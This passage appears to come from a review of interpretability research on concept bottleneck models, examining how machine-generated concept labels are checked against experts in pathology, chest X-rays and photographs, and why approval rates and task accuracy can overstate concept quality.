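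Zafeiriou and colleagues also used a separate collection of biopsies to test whether the named features influenced the grade. Their grading network receives all 2,048 features, so it could have ignored the 69 with names. When they set the named features for pattern 3 to zero, the network labelled 98% less tissue as pattern 3. The same test reduced the tissue labelled as pattern 4 by 49% and pattern 5 by 90%. Removing equally large random sets of unnamed features had much smaller effects, so the network does rely on the named ones. But about half of the pattern 4 labels remained, so a pathologist who checked only the named features would miss much of the evidence for that pattern. Zafeiriou and colleagues partly attribute this to glomeruloid glands, which belong to pattern 4 but have no named features of their own because pathologists so rarely agreed on them.

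## Concepts labelled by a model and checked by experts

The prostate project recruited 54 pathologists to label 1,015 small images. Few developers can afford that, and many now use an image-text model to produce the concept labels instead. If experts take part at all, they choose the list of concepts or check the results.

### From a list of words to a detector

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure. Developers ask a language model to list visual features that distinguish the classes. An image-text model then labels the training images. Depending on the model, each label is a similarity score between the image and the feature's name, a yes-or-no answer, or a box around the feature. The developers then train a concept bottleneck model on these labels, usually with a linear classifier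 as its second part.

The concept lists can include unsuitable entries before any labelling starts. In published systems for classifying birds, the filtered lists still included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, high-pitched song". A photograph contains no sound, so a detector for the song must respond to something else.

Testing can then be circular. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the same model labels both the training and test images, so a concept score on those test images measures agreement with the labelling model. Suppose that model labels a yes-or-no concept correctly in 80% of images, and a detector reproduces 95% of its labels. The measured concept accuracy is 95%, but the true accuracy is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if all the labels the detector disagrees with are correct,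 and 85% if they are all wrong.

### How well machine labels match human ones

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with existing human ones. They gave every system the dataset's own concepts so that poor concept lists would not affect the result. They used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts such as "red wall"; CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "moustache"; and the CUB bird photographs, with the usual 112 concepts.

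The next table gives precision (the share of the machine's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the human labels that the machine reproduces), averaged over concepts.

| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

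The models did worst on plain coloured shapes, which are easy for people to label. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial pictures differ too much from the training images, rather than that the models lack basic concepts such as red. CLIP outputs similarities, so the researchers fitted a classifier for each concept to turn its representation of an image into a yes or no. They presumably fitted these classifiers to the human labels, which would give CLIP an advantage.

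The good results on birds are less impressive than they look because the question to LLaVA began by naming the image's class. LLaVA could therefore answer using facts about the species learned in training, without finding the feature in the photograph. Such answers score well on CUB because its labels describe the species. De Santis and colleagues note that the published method that uses Grounding DINO also uses the class when labelling, which may explain part of its 0.97.

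Debole and colleagues call the human labels expert annotations, but for the birds these are the species votes of crowd workers. The labelling models were small or old by the standards of 2026. The researchers chose them because developers use such models to keep labelling costs down, but newer ones may well do better.

### Accurate answers from poor concepts

The same study trained bottleneck models on each kind of label. The tasks were detecting a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, predicting the celebrity's gender in CelebA and naming the species in CUB. Each cell gives the F1 score for the task and then the concept score against the human labels.

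| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

The CLIP-based model predicted gender better than the model trained on human labels, but its concepts were much worse. The two models performed almost equally well on the bird task. A developer who looked only at task accuracy would have no reason to prefer the human labels.

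Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as AUROC, but an average of 0.25 over 112 concepts would mean that the detectors usually ranked images without a concept above images with it, and the paper doesn't explain this. The scores would make more sense as the area under a precision–recall curve, where a random ranking scores about the same as the concept's frequency (12% on average in Shapes3D). Until someone clears this up, comparing the rows is safer than interpreting any single value.

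If the concepts are poor, the information about the task must come from somewhere else. To measure leakage, the researchers ranked the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class. They then predicted the class from the least relevant concept, from the two least relevant, and so on, once with the human labels and once with the detector's scores. Leakage is the amount by which the detector's scores predict the class better than the human labels do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

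On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the model trained on human labels and 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA's labels. In the second model, "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the concepts most mixed up with others. One would expect this if the question named the person's gender before asking about lipstick, but the study did not test that explanation.

Longer lists of concepts make the problem harder to see. The original systems used up to ten thousand concepts for the birds, and their reported task accuracy was higher than Debole and colleagues found with 112. The extra concepts can carry information about the class even if they mean nothing. De Santis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy.

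### Chest X-rays and one radiologist

A comparison on medical images should show whether involving experts in choosing the concepts helps. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a bottleneck model built on 17 concepts from a radiologist, such as "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart". The radiologist took about 20 minutes to make the list. A program then searched each X-ray's written report for matching phrases, skipped negated ones, and marked the concepts it found as present.

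Taking labels from radiology reports is far cheaper than having radiologists rate images, but the labels include only what the radiologist thought worth writing down. If a report describes a large mass and doesn't mention a small nodule, the nodule is labelled as absent.

The researchers used 3,590 test images to compare XpertXAI with XCBs, which derive concepts from the reports without expert input, and with CXR-LLaVA, which writes a report from the image. The last column, added here, gives the F1 score calculated from the published precision and recall.

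| Model | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Recalculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |

Averaging precision, recall and F1 over concepts in the same way can't explain the higher published F1 values, because the average of F1 scores never exceeds the F1 of the averaged precision and recall. The three measures may have been averaged in different ways. The models rank in the same order either way.

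XpertXAI had two advantages in this test. It learned from the same 17 concepts that the researchers used for scoring, while the XCBs had to find them without help. The researchers also counted XpertXAI's two highest-scoring concepts but the XCBs' top five. A longer list is more likely to include the right concept, but also more likely to include wrong ones, which probably accounts for some of the XCBs' low precision. So the result supports the radiologist's list, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of expert input.

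CXR-LLaVA missed more than half of the concepts in the reports. Its answers also depended on the wording of the question. It often described signs of lung cancer in a healthy X-ray when asked which features indicated the disease, but usually found none when asked whether any did. A labelling prompt that names the class, like the one for the birds, could cause the same error.

A radiologist with more than ten years of experience then judged six methods' explanations of 60 X-rays, 40 labelled as cancer and 20 as healthy. The radiologist scored each explanation from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Three methods that highlight parts of the image mostly scored 0, sometimes because they highlighted areas outside the lungs. XCBs scored well on the cancer images but often reported spurious features in healthy lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy images and most of the cancer images.

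This result is encouraging for the model, but it is one radiologist's opinion, and Rafferty and colleagues don't say whether the same radiologist had chosen the concepts. It would also have been difficult to hide which method produced each explanation, since one gave a heat map and the other a list of two words. The perfect result on healthy images was easier to achieve than it sounds, because the only concept for a healthy lung was "unremarkable". Even if all the radiologist's ratings were correct, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

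The radiologist's one criticism was that XpertXAI sometimes called a mass a nodule, or the reverse. This is a clear error in a test of concepts, since the two are separate items on the list, but an explanation with that error could still seem relevant to someone looking for signs of cancer.

### Naming a network's own features

Instead of starting from a list of words, researchers can extract features from a trained network and name them afterwards. They often use a sparse autoencoder, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did for prostate tissue. To find features, h, that can rebuild the network's activations, a, training minimises

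‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the rebuilt version, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature values and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

De Santis and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a feature and ten that didn't, and asked it to name the feature. They warn that such a name is "only a hypothesis". The model then labelled up to about 1,000 images per concept, and each time it also saw the 25 images that activated the feature most. Its answer could therefore depend on resemblance to those examples as well as on the name, whereas an expert given only the name would have to rely on the name's meaning.

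Experts who check a feature by looking at its strongest examples can be misled too. Suppose a feature is active in 500 images. The top 25 all show cribriform glands, but only 40% of the other 475 do. An expert who sees only the top 25 will approve the name "cribriform glands", yet it fits only 215 of the 500 images, or 43%.

In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten sparse features recovered up to 87.8% of a larger model's performance on later tasks. The rebuilt activations accounted for up to 94.1% of the variation in the originals. A language model named the features. Neither figure depends on those names, so the results are evidence that the features are informative but not that the names are correct.

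The pathology study by Zafeiriou and colleagues is a stronger test because pathologists had already marked the named features, without seeing any autoencoder output. Only about 3% of the sparse features got a name from those marks. Asking a model to name every feature would have produced far more names, but without expert ratings to support them.

Experts may also have to repeat any such check after a developer retrains the autoencoder, because the new features may differ from the ones they approved. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title gives its finding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

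*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) notes that earlier work on sparse features in pathology relied on human review or cell annotations to interpret them. The paper uses gene data to test whether a network has a sparse feature that tracks a cell's identity. This provides an external criterion for cell types, but not for an appearance such as "poorly formed gland".

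### Three questions for an expert

Researchers describe all of these checks as expert validation, but the expert's task differs. In some, experts judge whether a feature is present before they see any label, which gives a rating in the usual sense. In others, they approve or reject a label the model has produced, or judge whether an explanation would help a clinician.

Approval is easier to get than an independent match. Let p be the share of the machine's "present" labels that an expert would also have given blind. Of the remaining labels, the expert accepts a share, a, once they appear on the screen, perhaps because the feature is borderline or the machine seems confident. If the expert never rejects a label that he or she would have given blind, the approval rate is

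A = p + (1 − p)a

so p = (A − a) / (1 − a). The same approval rate of 85% is compatible with very different values of p.

| Share of other labels the expert accepts when shown (a) | Share the expert would have given blind (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% |

Researchers could estimate *a* by including labels they know to be wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did something similar with diagnoses. Clinicians agreed with the model in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately let it get wrong. A diagnosis isn't a concept, and those cases may have been hard, but if *a* were 86%, we could learn nothing about *p* from an approval rate of 85%. The knee graders were in a similar position, because a tool had filled in their forms beforehand.

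Expert approval also covers only the labels that the model produced. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show a nodule, and the model marks 50 of those 200 and no others. An expert who reviews the 50 labels will approve them all, but will not discover that the model missed the other 150 X-rays without also examining the unmarked images.

A concept's usefulness is even weaker evidence that it is present in the image. Doctors may find a correct concept useless because they would have seen it anyway, or find a wrong one helpful because it supports a plausible diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of the 22 that measured usefulness directly, 20 reported a positive result. Only six directly tested safety, such as whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those reported a positive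 result.

In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In another study, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Most of the reviewed studies used heat maps, and only six used concepts, which is too few to establish how well concept explanations perform. The samples are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, though this is more than the one clinician who judged the chest X-ray explanations.

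### What a five-point scale can hide

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) provides unusually detailed data on approval for everyday photographs. The researchers used software to mark the area of each photograph that shows a given concept, such as a colour, an object or an action. Three models then chose the best of several candidate areas or rejected them all, and a choice needed two votes. Three human reviewers, whom the paper doesn't describe as experts, rated 500 randomly chosen results.

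| Reviewer | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 19.4% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 4.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 60.6% | 1.2% | 10.8% | 0.2% | 87.8% |

Chen and colleagues calculated the approval rates by counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as positive and every other answer, including "neutral", as negative. The reviewers look similar when their answers are grouped this way, but not on the full scale. Based on how often each reviewer used each answer, Reviewers 1 and 3 can have given the same answer on at most 44% of the items. If only "strongly agree" counted as positive, Reviewer 3 would go from the most lenient of the three to by far the strictest, with an approval rate of 27% compared with 75% for Reviewer 1. As with plus disease, people may see much the same thing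 but use the scale differently.

After the cut, agreement among the reviewers was 77.8%. They approved most items, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance. If 77.8% is the share of items on which all three agreed, the share expected by chance at these approval rates is 57%, and the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.49. If it is an average over pairs of reviewers, the corrected agreement is only about 0.23.

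All three models made the same choice in only 18% of cases, yet the reviewers approved 83% of the sampled results on average, which suggests that approval can be permissive. Several candidate areas may be acceptable for one concept, so a reviewer can approve an area they would probably not have drawn themselves. This is harmless if any reasonable area will do, and Chen and colleagues wanted only a reasonable area. It would matter if someone cited the 83% as the rate at which people and machines mark the same area.

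### The cost of asking blind

A blind check of the chest X-ray model would have been feasible. Rating all 17 concepts in the 60 images takes 1,020 yes-or-no answers, or just under three hours at ten seconds each, and the radiologist already scored 360 explanations. Blind ratings would also have recorded features the model missed, so the researchers could have calculated sensitivity and specificity for each concept that occurred often enough.

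They could have shown the explanations afterwards and asked about their relevance. The number of answers that changed after the radiologist saw the model's label would estimate the label's influence, although some changes would correct oversights. With blind ratings from at least three radiologists, the alternative annotator test could also compare the model with each of them. An approval rate can't be used for that, because the radiologists would have seen the model's answer before giving their own.
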